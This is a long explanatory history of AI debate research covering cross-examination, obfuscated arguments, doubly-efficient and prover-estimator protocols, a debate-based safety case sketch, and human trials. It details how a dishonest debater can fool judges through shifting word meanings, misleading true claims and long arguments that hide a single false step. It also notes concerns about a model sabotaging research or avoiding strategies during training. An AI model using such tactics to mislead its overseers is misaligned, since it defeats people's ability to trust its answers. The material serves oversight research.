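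The argument depends on two meanings of "the iceberg". If the term means only the ice, more of it is under water after the air escapes, but the water doesn't rise because the ice has only moved into space that the ice and air filled together before. If it means the ice and the air, an increase in displacement would make the water rise, but displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use the first meaning when the honest debater questioned whether displacement increased, and the second when the honest debater questioned whether the water would spill.

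Barnes and colleagues found still more possible meanings in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". It can mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity, or that force minus the slight lift from the surrounding air.

The honest debater could try to explain that the opponent had used the word in one sense earlier and was now using it in another. This explanation took up a lot of the character limit, was hard for judges to follow, and didn't work reliably. The team also couldn't make debaters lose for being ambiguous, because honest debaters have to use ambiguous words too. Displacement is a fairly simple concept, and the team expected the problem to be much worse in subjects further from the judge's experience.

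### Cross-examination

Barnes first considered having debaters list every claim they might need before the debate began, then restricting them to that list. She gave up the idea because an opponent could take the debate in far too many directions. She told Filan that she discussed the problem with Christiano, and that the solution came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. The rules could instead let an opponent question an earlier version of a debater.

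When a debater writes a claim, an objection or an answer, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later question the copy, with each question and each answer limited to 200 characters. The copy has no information about what happened later in the debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the part of the argument now in dispute. The opponent may ask the same question around ten times and show the judge whichever answer helps most. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the answers a debater quotes.

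In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. Barnes and colleagues consider the possible replies:

- If the copy usually answers "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that more ice is under water and points out that this doesn't mean that the total displacement has increased.
- If it usually answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air doesn't sink but escapes.
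- If it refuses to choose, the honest debater rephrases the question to meet any reasonable complaint, and then shows the judge the evasive replies.

If a copy answers inconsistently, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. The dishonest debater therefore has to commit to one meaning from the start or risk exposure. The rule also prevents some of the evasion in the free-text debates, because debaters can no longer wait to take a position until they know which one would help them. If both debaters' copies agree on a point, the judge can take it as settled.

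Barnes and colleagues thought that a dishonest debater might still beat cross-examination with some mixture of evasion and inconsistency. They were optimistic because an argument needs specific claims to succeed, so a debater who won't say whether C is true can't then use C as a premise.

### Why cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP

Under the 2018 rules, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, by the theorem from that year, but no problem outside it. The judge has to be able to read the transcript, so it can't be very long. A computer can therefore find out who would win by trying every possible continuation in turn, with only enough memory to hold one transcript at a time.

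The complexity class NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it is larger. For problems in NEXP, a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof can be exponentially long.

Barnes and colleagues explain the difference with a computation of 2ⁿ steps. The full contents of its memory at any step, called its state, are too large to fit in the transcript. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the computation ends in state C. The halving method from 2018 needs the exact state at the halfway point, but here the dishonest debater can only summarise each state, and many different states fit the same summary.

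In the first round this does little harm. The starting state determines what the halfway state should be, and the honest debater can ask about a single bit to find out which half to challenge. But after two rounds, the debaters have only summaries of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch. A huge number of possible middle states may fit the beginning, and a huge number may fit the end, even though none fits both. In this mathematical version of the iceberg problem, the honest debater knows that there is an error but can't find out which half it is in with a manageable number of questions.

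With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the beginning, for the value of bit *i* in state *k*. The copy's answers can't depend on which part of the computation is in dispute. If it gives one answer more than half the time for every *i* and *k*, those answers define a complete sequence of states S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, as if the dishonest debater had written out the whole computation in advance. The honest debater can then find a wrong step in that sequence and steer the debate towards it, repeatedly halving the disputed stretch until only the step from Sⱼ to Sⱼ₊₁ remains. A single step changes only a few bits, so the judge can check it.

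The dishonest debater can also give the judge different values for those few bits so that the step looks correct. But then at least one value differs from the saved copy's usual answer. The honest debater can ask the copy about that bit several times and, with high probability, show the judge an answer that contradicts the value. In effect, the judge checks one place in an exponentially long document without anyone having to write it out.

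Like the PSPACE theorem, this argument assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the honest debater knows how the dishonest one would answer any question. Barnes and colleagues justify the second assumption by making the debaters copies of the same model. But two copies working separately could each concentrate on their own case and know little about the other's. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would also share activations, the intermediate values a network computes while working on an answer.

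Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game might have no stable solution. The dishonest debater wants its answers to be consistent with those of its own saved copies but unpredictable to the honest debater, even though all of them are the same model. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players. Both members of a pair must make the same move or lose, and they can't coordinate without the other pair knowing. It is unclear what training would produce in such a game.

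Later theorists kept cross-examination, but some use the term for something simpler. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines it as questioning independent copies that can't communicate. In its basic protocol, one debater writes out an entire computation, the other gives the location of a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that location. The recursive method in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) similarly has one debater carry out the judge's calculation while the other points to an alleged error. In the protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines, the cross-examiner either accepts the opponent's claim at each step or stops the debate to dispute it, without asking any questions.

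### How people imitated saved copies

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team needed rules for human debaters that would have a similar effect. Under one rule, if a debater gave an answer about an earlier statement that the opponent had not expected, the debate returned to the round in which the statement appeared. The debater confirmed the answer, and the opponent could then make different moves from there. If a debate ended without going back, both sides had correctly predicted the answers they needed. The rule depended on good faith, because a losing debater could keep claiming to be surprised and prevent the debate from finishing.

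The team also proposed, but had not yet tested, a version for pairs. Say Ann and Ben debate while their partners wait outside. Both debaters can add notes on what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Ann asks Ben about a statement he made in round 2 and suspects that his answer changes its meaning, she can challenge the answer. Ben's partner then comes in, reads the debate and notes only up to that statement, and answers the same question. Ann's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and tries to guess which answer is from Ben's partner. If the guess is right, Ann's team wins. The idea is that an answer Ben has adapted to later events should look different from the answer of someone who doesn't know about them.

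A commenter on the write-up pointed out that a team expecting to lose the debate should make a challenge even if it suspects nothing, because a blind guess is right half the time. Another suggestion was to use yes-or-no questions and declare Ann the winner if Ben and his partner disagreed. Ann could then win by asking something so obscure that two honest people might easily give different answers, while Ben's team could protect itself by always saying yes. During 2020 the OpenAI team moved to a simpler version, in which the partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and then answers the questions in the debater's place. This rewards debaters for leaving clear notes about what they mean.

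### The repairs of 2020

Barnes and Christiano kept revising the rules in 2020 as they found new ways for the dishonest side to win. One weakness, left over from the free-text trials, was that a dishonest debater could make only true claims that together gave a misleading impression. The honest debater gained nothing by challenging any one of them, because each would hold up when debated in its own round. The team therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything both debaters had said in that round. The honest debater could choose this meta-debate question as the subject of the next round and explain why the true claims did not support the conclusion.

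Under the revised rules, both debaters also answer a question, and the judge decides which answer is better rather than which is true. Deciding whether a claim is true can be hard. Barnes gave Filan the example of the statement that the king of France is bald, when France has no king. Judging which answer is better also lets a debater who isn't sure give a cautious answer and beat an overconfident one.

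The new wording also brings in the judge's values. A debater might argue that an answer is better because choosing it would have good consequences. Barnes thought this was hard to avoid, since even a true answer can be unhelpful. Filan, who is Australian but lives in the United States, suggested that "he is Australian" would be a true but unhelpful answer for someone who wants to know where he lives.

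The team also needed a rule for choosing the next claim that didn't leave the choice to the dishonest debater. If a random draw decided who chose, a dishonest debater could pick the same question whenever it won the draw, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could check. The team introduced recursion payments, which are small deductions from the score of whoever chooses. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to accept the deduction. If neither is, the debate ends. If one is, that debater takes the deduction and chooses. If both are, one is picked at random to do so. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept several deductions, because winning will more than make up for them. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to find, so the deductions only lower its score.

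Probabilities caused a different problem, because training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

The team replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best average score when they state the probabilities they believe. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater states 98% while the dishonest debater states 99.99%. Under a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, relative to the honest one if the claim is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, if it is false. Exaggerating therefore helps 98% of the time but lowers the dishonest debater's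 score by an average of about 0.09 per debate (0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09).

The last of these repairs dealt with answers that depend on each other. A dishonest debater might argue that if A and B are both true, the honest answer must be wrong. The honest debater may know that A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a probability of 50% doesn't express this, because it leaves open the possibility that both are true. The team therefore had both debaters answer each question assuming that its writer had answered their own earlier questions correctly. If the dishonest debater asks about A, says that it is true, and then asks about B, the honest debater can give A a probability of 50% and then give B a probability of zero, assuming A is true.

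### What the team measured

In its posts, the team gave no judge accuracy for free-text debates, separate claims or cross-examination, and didn't say whether any version reached the 90% target. The evidence that the new rules were better consists of examples, theoretical arguments and the team's impression that cross-examination "seems to help in practice". In her interview with Filan, Barnes said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work.

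The examples show that particular tricks are possible, and in the iceberg case it is easy to see why the trick works. They don't show how often the tricks would work on a new judge or how much a rule reduces their success. The team also didn't compare formats on the same questions with the same debaters. Its complaints about free text come mainly from physics puzzles, where a judge has little to check an argument against, so they may not apply to a debate that a quotation can settle.

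By August 2020 the team was preparing a more systematic test. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for volunteers who were very good at argument and deception and who believed that a dishonest strategy could win. They would face honest debaters trained by the team and paid $30 an hour. The questions were mostly harder problems from *Thinking Physics*, with a few probability puzzles. The team planned a small pilot to find flaws in the procedure, after which it might add more players or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

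The judges were again Mechanical Turk workers, who now had five minutes to decide the final round. Online workers had judged poorly during the project, partly through inattention, so the team had introduced a screening test. To qualify, a worker had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which kept out people who might solve the puzzles alone. Another person, who had not seen the debate, could answer debaters' questions about what a puzzle's wording meant. The team's posts don't give win rates for these matches.

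Barnes told Filan that the team thought its rule changes had fixed ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point. The team had no such fix for long false arguments whose error neither debater could find.

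## False arguments whose error nobody can locate, and the structured protocols proposed since

An obfuscated argument is a long false argument whose error neither debater can locate, although both know the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments. Irving and others had warned years earlier that an honest debater might need an impractical amount of computation to play well. The human trials suggested that a dishonest debater could cause this problem on purpose, in ordinary language.

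### Hiding one false claim among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with an example from formal logic. The dishonest debater has to defend a claim F that both debaters know is false. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both that A is true and that A implies F.

A dishonest debater can argue for a false statement F by claiming both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, because an implication with a false conclusion is false if A is true and true if A is false. The honest debater knows there is an error but has only an even chance of picking the right claim to attack.

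The dishonest debater can defend each claim in the same way. To support A, they pick another uncertain statement B and claim that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. To support "A implies F", they pick C and repeat the pattern. There are now four claims, and the one that is false depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| A | B | C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
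| true | either | true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | either | false | if C implies (A implies F), then A implies F |
| false | true | either | B implies A |
| false | false | either | if B implies A, then A |

Each further split doubles the number of claims, but only one is false. After ten splits there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, so a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error. Recursion doesn't help, because the honest debater would have to guess the half containing the error ten times in a row.

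The 2018 prime-counting debate also had 1,024 possible endings, but Bob won it in ten steps because he knew the true number of primes in every half.

In ordinary language, the dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated false assumptions from which almost anything follows.

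### Why an honest argument can look the same

A judge who distrusted every long argument in which nobody can find a mistake would also distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. A quick mathematical test shows that it does, without finding them. The honest debater gives the test's result and a proof that the test is reliable.

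The dishonest debater chooses a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. They choose X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false. An honest debater who could reliably tell which claim was false could factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can say only that one of the claims must be wrong, because a primality test has shown that factors exist.

But the dishonest debater can also say that one of the steps in the honest debater's proof must be wrong, though they don't know which. However far the debaters expand either argument, they reach a claim that one calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The claims the judge checks are always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one. To tell the arguments apart, the judge would have to check so many claims that the debaters might as well write everything out.

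Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could probably explain that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake counts in the proof's favour. Debate has more difficulty when the honest debater can't make this case to the judge. An experienced physicist, for example, may feel that one way of setting up a problem is clean and another is likely to cause trouble, but have no argument for this beyond having solved many similar problems.

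An honest expert often reaches an answer by intuition and then has to build a longer argument that a layperson can follow. So a debater is not necessarily being dishonest if their argument differs from the reasoning that led them to their answer.

### The evidence from the physics puzzles

The team drew dishonest argument trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the team saw no easier way to find it than reading every claim. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build a tree like this for every physics question they had been studying.

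Barnes and Christiano also drew two partial honest trees for comparison. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. Its largest disagreement at the bottom was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. The other tree had more than 20 claims but reached the bottom in only one branch, and the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim.

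These trees are evidence that skilled insiders could build arguments that confused other insiders. A commenter asked whether the team had shown the trees to other experts to see if they could find the flaw. The answer was "Not systematically", with the caveat that models might be able to use the strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it, so a test on people might not settle the matter.

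Barnes herself later had some doubts about the finding. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she said the general recipe might well fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. She also thought the honest debaters in the trials might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

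Barnes and Christiano stressed that obfuscated arguments are "not just an artifact of our structured debate mechanism". They gave examples from a free-text format in which one debater explains and the other questions, and from completely unstructured exchanges. In a structured debate, obfuscation leads directly to a win because the verdict depends on the last disputed claim, which in an obfuscated argument is nearly always true. They found it less clear how much obfuscation helps a dishonest debater in free text, where evasion, ambiguity and deliberate misreading are also available. Michael and colleagues later reported that obfuscation was not a significant problem in their free-text debates about a hidden story.

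### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume unlimited computing power, which real models don't have. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model could still use its own concepts to navigate a very large argument and expand only the parts the judge needed to see. The physics puzzles convinced them that this was too optimistic.

They concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, a judge can trust only answers in the class MA. These are, roughly, questions whose answers have a proof of manageable length that a checker allowed to toss coins can verify. Debate was originally attractive because it seemed to work for PSPACE and NEXP, which also include questions whose full arguments are exponentially long.

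Barnes and Christiano believed that this limit mattered in practice. An expert can reasonably be 90% confident about many questions, but there are far fewer on which the expert could write an argument that justifies the same confidence to a layperson, one checkable step at a time.

They still thought a judge could trust two kinds of argument. One is small enough for a random search to find any flaw. The other is so robust that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Later theorists developed protocols for both.

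### Doubly-efficient debate

The protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, mostly require a debater to write out the whole argument, and people judge only the step that the opponent disputes. Because every step is written out, an honest opponent can find an error by reading through the argument.

The name refers to two kinds of efficiency. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. And the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If a model drafted a legal contract, people would have to examine only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

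The protocol also allows for disagreement between people. Suppose a debater is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one study for a flaw in its method. It has to state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If the opponent thinks this figure is wrong, it stops the debate, and human raters judge whether the flaw is there. The first debater wins if the share of raters who agree is close enough to 75%.

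The 2023 protocol also solves the problem of dishonestly chosen random steps, which Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum, which determines what happens at that step. If either number is truly random, the result is too, so a dishonest debater can't control it alone.

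The guarantee depends on how sensitive the final answer is to human opinion. If a small change in people's judgments can change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much, the number of judgments needed grows with K², so it is constant only if K is. Even with K = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one disputed step. Theorists often choose such figures to keep a proof simple, so this is not an estimate of how many samples a practical version would need.

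A more serious restriction is that the debater has to write an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to making a programmer document all code so thoroughly that the documentation answers any possible criticism. Their 2023 protocols work within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described, but do not establish whether an honest debater could win efficiently without a complete written argument.

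*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead proposes protocols with a single prover for the same kind of problem, so the judge doesn't need a second debater.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol brings back recursion but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. A round works like this:

1. Bob has already given a probability for the current claim. Alice says whether it is too high, too low or about right.
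2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. He can make it depend on whether earlier subclaims are true.
3. The judge, or a fixed procedure, works out what these probabilities imply about the current claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
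4. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true and compares the verdict with Bob's probability. The game is zero-sum. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error more than recovers her earlier losses.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the older recursion rules, an honest opponent had to attack one subclaim and would usually choose a true one. Under the newer protocol, Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Her average gain is also zero if she says 90% is too high. Bob doesn't have to find the mistake, as long as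 Alice can't tell whether a given probability is too high or too low.

### Why true arguments have to be stable

Bob can also use this kind of caution against a true argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on every one of them. To deny the conclusion, Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% probability, which is consistent with his denial and only ten percentage points too low. Alice gains only 0.1 by pointing out the error. If Bob does the same at each level, his error falls to 0.01 at the second and 0.001 at the third.

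Now suppose the conclusion holds if any six of the ten subclaims are true. To deny it, Bob has to say that at least five are false, so at least one of his probabilities must be wrong by 50 percentage points or more. After three such levels, he is still wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. In the example, ρ is 10 when the conclusion needs all ten subclaims and 2 when it needs any six. With d levels, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ. For three levels, that is 1,000 in the first case and 8 in the second, ignoring constant factors.

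This definition comes from the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The original definition was stricter and required errors to shrink as they passed from subclaims to the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however much computing power Bob has. Second, whatever Alice does, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about this minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so lying lowers her reward. Bob needs more computing power than Alice to do this, but the theorem limits how much he needs.

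Only the first result requires stability. Alice may lose with a true argument if it is unstable, but instability doesn't help her win with a false one. The protocol therefore gives up some correct answers to protect against obfuscated arguments.

The second result proves that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find it in training. The proof builds the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities against the true answers, and finding those answers could take exponential computation. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The guarantee applies to average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

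An argument can be made stable with enough independent evidence for each claim, because the majority of the evidence can then outweigh a few errors. But the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. If it isn't, developers who use this method also lose the guarantee against false answers. The method is a poor fit for mathematical proofs because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and using debate for less exact ones.

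### Objections to the 2025 protocol

Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she said the protocol didn't solve her original examples. Jacob Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), asked why showing that obfuscation threatens only the protocol's ability to recognise true answers wasn't a significant advance. Barnes replied that she had always seen this as the problem. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then reject many honest arguments too.

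She also thought the 2025 definition of stability was very demanding because it ruled out any argument in which errors could accumulate. In her view, the important factor was how quickly a judge gains evidence about who is lying as the debate moves through the argument. The 2026 definition is closer to this, since it allows errors to accumulate but requires more training debates the faster they do, though an argument that depends on every step still benefits little.

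Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the debaters have the same knowledge and methods, such as two copies of one model. If Alice were much stronger or very different, she might be able to use arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

Charlie Steiner suggested that humans might have a consistent bias, such as a tendency to rate negative-sounding claims as improbable. Alice could then choose subclaims on which human judgments contradict one another. Bob would have to disagree with the judge or contradict himself, and would lose either way. Irving agreed that bias was a big issue. Debate is only a faster way to approximate what a judge would decide after examining every branch of the argument, and even that judge might be wrong. He thought better protocols might protect against some of these biases.

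Neither paper on these protocols contains an experiment with people or language models, and the July 2026 version of the second still lists experiments with models as future work. Irving said that follow-up experiments on debate and other oversight methods since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped for datasets designed to provoke them and for more trials with people. Barnes wanted trials in which well-trained judges engage deeply and are required to reach the right answer very reliably. An experiment that aims only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

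### A safety case that depends on the protocol

AISI researchers had planned to use prover-estimator debate before it was published. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe to use for research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch covers the danger that the system could sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Irving is an author of both the sketch and the protocol.

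The argument has four parts: the system has learned in training to play the debate game well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, the system keeps doing this in use, and its few remaining errors can't cause a disaster. The second part depends on the protocol. Buhl and colleagues imagine simulated human judges examining the whole tree of arguments, which would take far too much computation in practice. Debate has to reach nearly the same answers as those judges would, and it won't if obfuscated arguments can win.

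The developer would therefore need a proof that the protocol prevents this, and evidence that small errors in probability don't change the answers. Buhl and colleagues did not yet know how to support the claim about small errors, so they left its place in the diagram blank. They think a lack of stability would make the system less useful, because it would not answer the affected questions. They also have no reliable way to show that a model isn't avoiding successful strategies during training so that they won't be reinforced. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

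Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination. Buhl and colleagues warn that Alice could change a term's meaning between subclaims, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg". If people judge only the claims at the bottom of the tree, they may never see the two uses together. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine cross-examination with Bob's probabilities.

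## People judging debates about a hidden story, 2022–2023: the return to free text

In 2022, researchers at NYU began experiments in which human debaters wrote ordinary prose about a story and supported it with excerpts. They used none of the rules that OpenAI's team had developed for separate claims, recursion and cross-examination. In the first two studies, the arguments didn't help the judges. In the third, which had longer debates and let judges ask questions, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

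### One argument for each answer

For the one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through Upwork, a freelancing platform. Each writer read a text of about 5,000 words and argued for one of two answers to a question about it. The argument could be up to 500 characters, and the writer added one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters each. The researchers didn't tell the writers which answer was correct. Whenever a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because a wrong answer is harder to defend.

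The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. They had unlimited time to read the question and the two answers, but once they started the timer they had 90 seconds with the text. In one condition they had only the text. In another they also had the excerpts the two writers had picked, and could click on an excerpt to go to its place in the text. In the full condition they had the arguments too. The workers rotated through all three conditions but never saw the same question twice.

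Parrish and colleagues had picked wrong answers that tempted readers in a hurry, readers who had finished the text, or both. They report accuracy separately for these groups:

| Readers tempted by the wrong answer | Text only | Text and excerpts | Text, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| both groups (about half the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| only those in a hurry | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
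| only those who had finished | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The excerpts helped judges in every group, but accuracy was 1.6 to 4.6 points lower when judges saw the arguments and excerpts together than when they saw the excerpts alone. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

The excerpts are already part of a debate, since each side chooses what it wants the judge to see. The study therefore tested whether prose helps a judge who already has evidence picked by two opponents, and here it didn't. In a survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the excerpts were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no difference. Twenty-one had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. Judges also favoured whichever answer had more excerpts. In the full condition, each additional excerpt for an answer made them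 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose it.

The 90-second reading limit probably doesn't explain the result. Half the judges in the full condition finished within 57 seconds, and in a pilot, giving judges 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference. The two writers had worked independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's argument, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was the cause.

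### A round of counter-arguments

In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the existing arguments and hiring professional writers to attack them, with new excerpts as support. They told the writers to respond to the existing argument, not just argue for the other answer.

The judges were also chosen more carefully. Thirty-two freelancers took part in a pilot, and the 16 who did best continued to the main experiment. They gave one judgment after the first arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each. For comparison, they also judged with the text and excerpts alone.

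Judges could abstain. At first, the scoring made it worthwhile to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure of their answer. The judges turned out to be more confident than the researchers had expected, so the researchers raised this threshold to 75% and reminded them that abstaining was far better than being wrong. After the counter-arguments, the results were:

| Judges should abstain below | Material besides the text | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
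|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence | excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% confidence | excerpts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% confidence | excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% confidence | excerpts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments again had no significant effect on accuracy, and the counter-arguments didn't either. Under the 60% threshold, judges who read arguments were correct 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after them.

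Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments failed to help the judges. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments for quality, the average was above 7 out of 10, and arguments for correct answers scored higher than arguments for wrong ones. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

### The reasons for free text

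The NYU researchers did not return to OpenAI's rules after these results. Sam Bowman, who had worked on both studies, and Tamera Lanham later wrote the agenda for free-text debate. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quoted this agenda about nine months after it was written, with a warning not to read it as a precise specification.

OpenAI's team had written a new rule for each trick it discovered, but Bowman and Lanham wanted the debaters and the judge to learn their own norms through training. The judge would practise extensively with a fixed group of debaters on questions with known answers, while the debaters learned to win. For example, a judge who kept getting answers wrong after letting a debater dodge a question could learn to hold evasion against that debater, who would then have a reason to stop.

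The researchers expected a verdict on the whole transcript to be less sensitive to a single error. In a structured debate, one mistake about the final claim, or a poor choice of which claim to pursue, can decide the outcome. A judge who reads the whole exchange can get one point wrong and still reach the right answer.

To deal with obfuscated arguments, the agenda lets a judge leave a debate undecided when they can't tell whether a long argument is sound. In his December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said that a judge should report 50–50 if a debater hasn't made a complete case, even if the judge thinks that debater was clearer, more cooperative and better at answering objections. He was content for many debates to remain unresolved as long as the resolved ones were right.

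The opponent has a smaller role in this scheme than in OpenAI's, where judges could trust a claim that a capable opponent had not challenged. An audience member asked Bowman what would happen if both debaters lacked the right theory and so missed an error. Bowman answered that the judge has to check the sources and the logic, and that a winning case would often be close to a proof. He still wanted an opponent as a second safeguard in case the judge made a mistake.

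Bowman and Lanham conceded that their approach makes some questions extremely resource-intensive or even impossible to resolve. In the talk, Bowman said he meant questions where even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, for instance because it involves exponentially many cases. He acknowledged that Irving and colleagues had designed debate with such questions in mind. If these questions turned out to be central to safety, researchers would have to return to that design and solve its remaining theoretical problems.

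### The reply from the structured side

Supporters of structured debate can answer that this concession gives up most of debate's appeal, which was that people could trust conclusions whose full justification nobody could read. If the winning side must present something close to a proof that the judge can check, the judge learns only what an expert could have explained in full.

Allowing undecided verdicts doesn't remove the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano described either, because a judge who declines to rule on every argument that might be obfuscated will also decline to rule on honest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think obfuscation is likely to arise unplanned in some recursive debates, but they kept recursion.

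Michael and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that, in the worst case, judges could rule only when one side has positively proved its answer. This would sacrifice some of the power of the 2018 proposal, in which an opponent's failure to refute an argument counts in the argument's favour. They hope judges can rely more on such failures as debaters improve and judges learn how skilled the debaters are.

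The two-turn study gives a rough idea of how many correct verdicts are lost when judges abstain to avoid errors. Among judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments, the higher threshold reduced wrong verdicts by 7.4 percentage points and correct ones by 7.5. Of the remaining verdicts, 83% were correct, up from 78%. One of the Anthropic update's authors also commented that letting judges abstain makes the honest debater's job harder. Anthropic's 2023 experiments required judges to choose an answer, mainly for simplicity.

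### The rules of the 2023 debates

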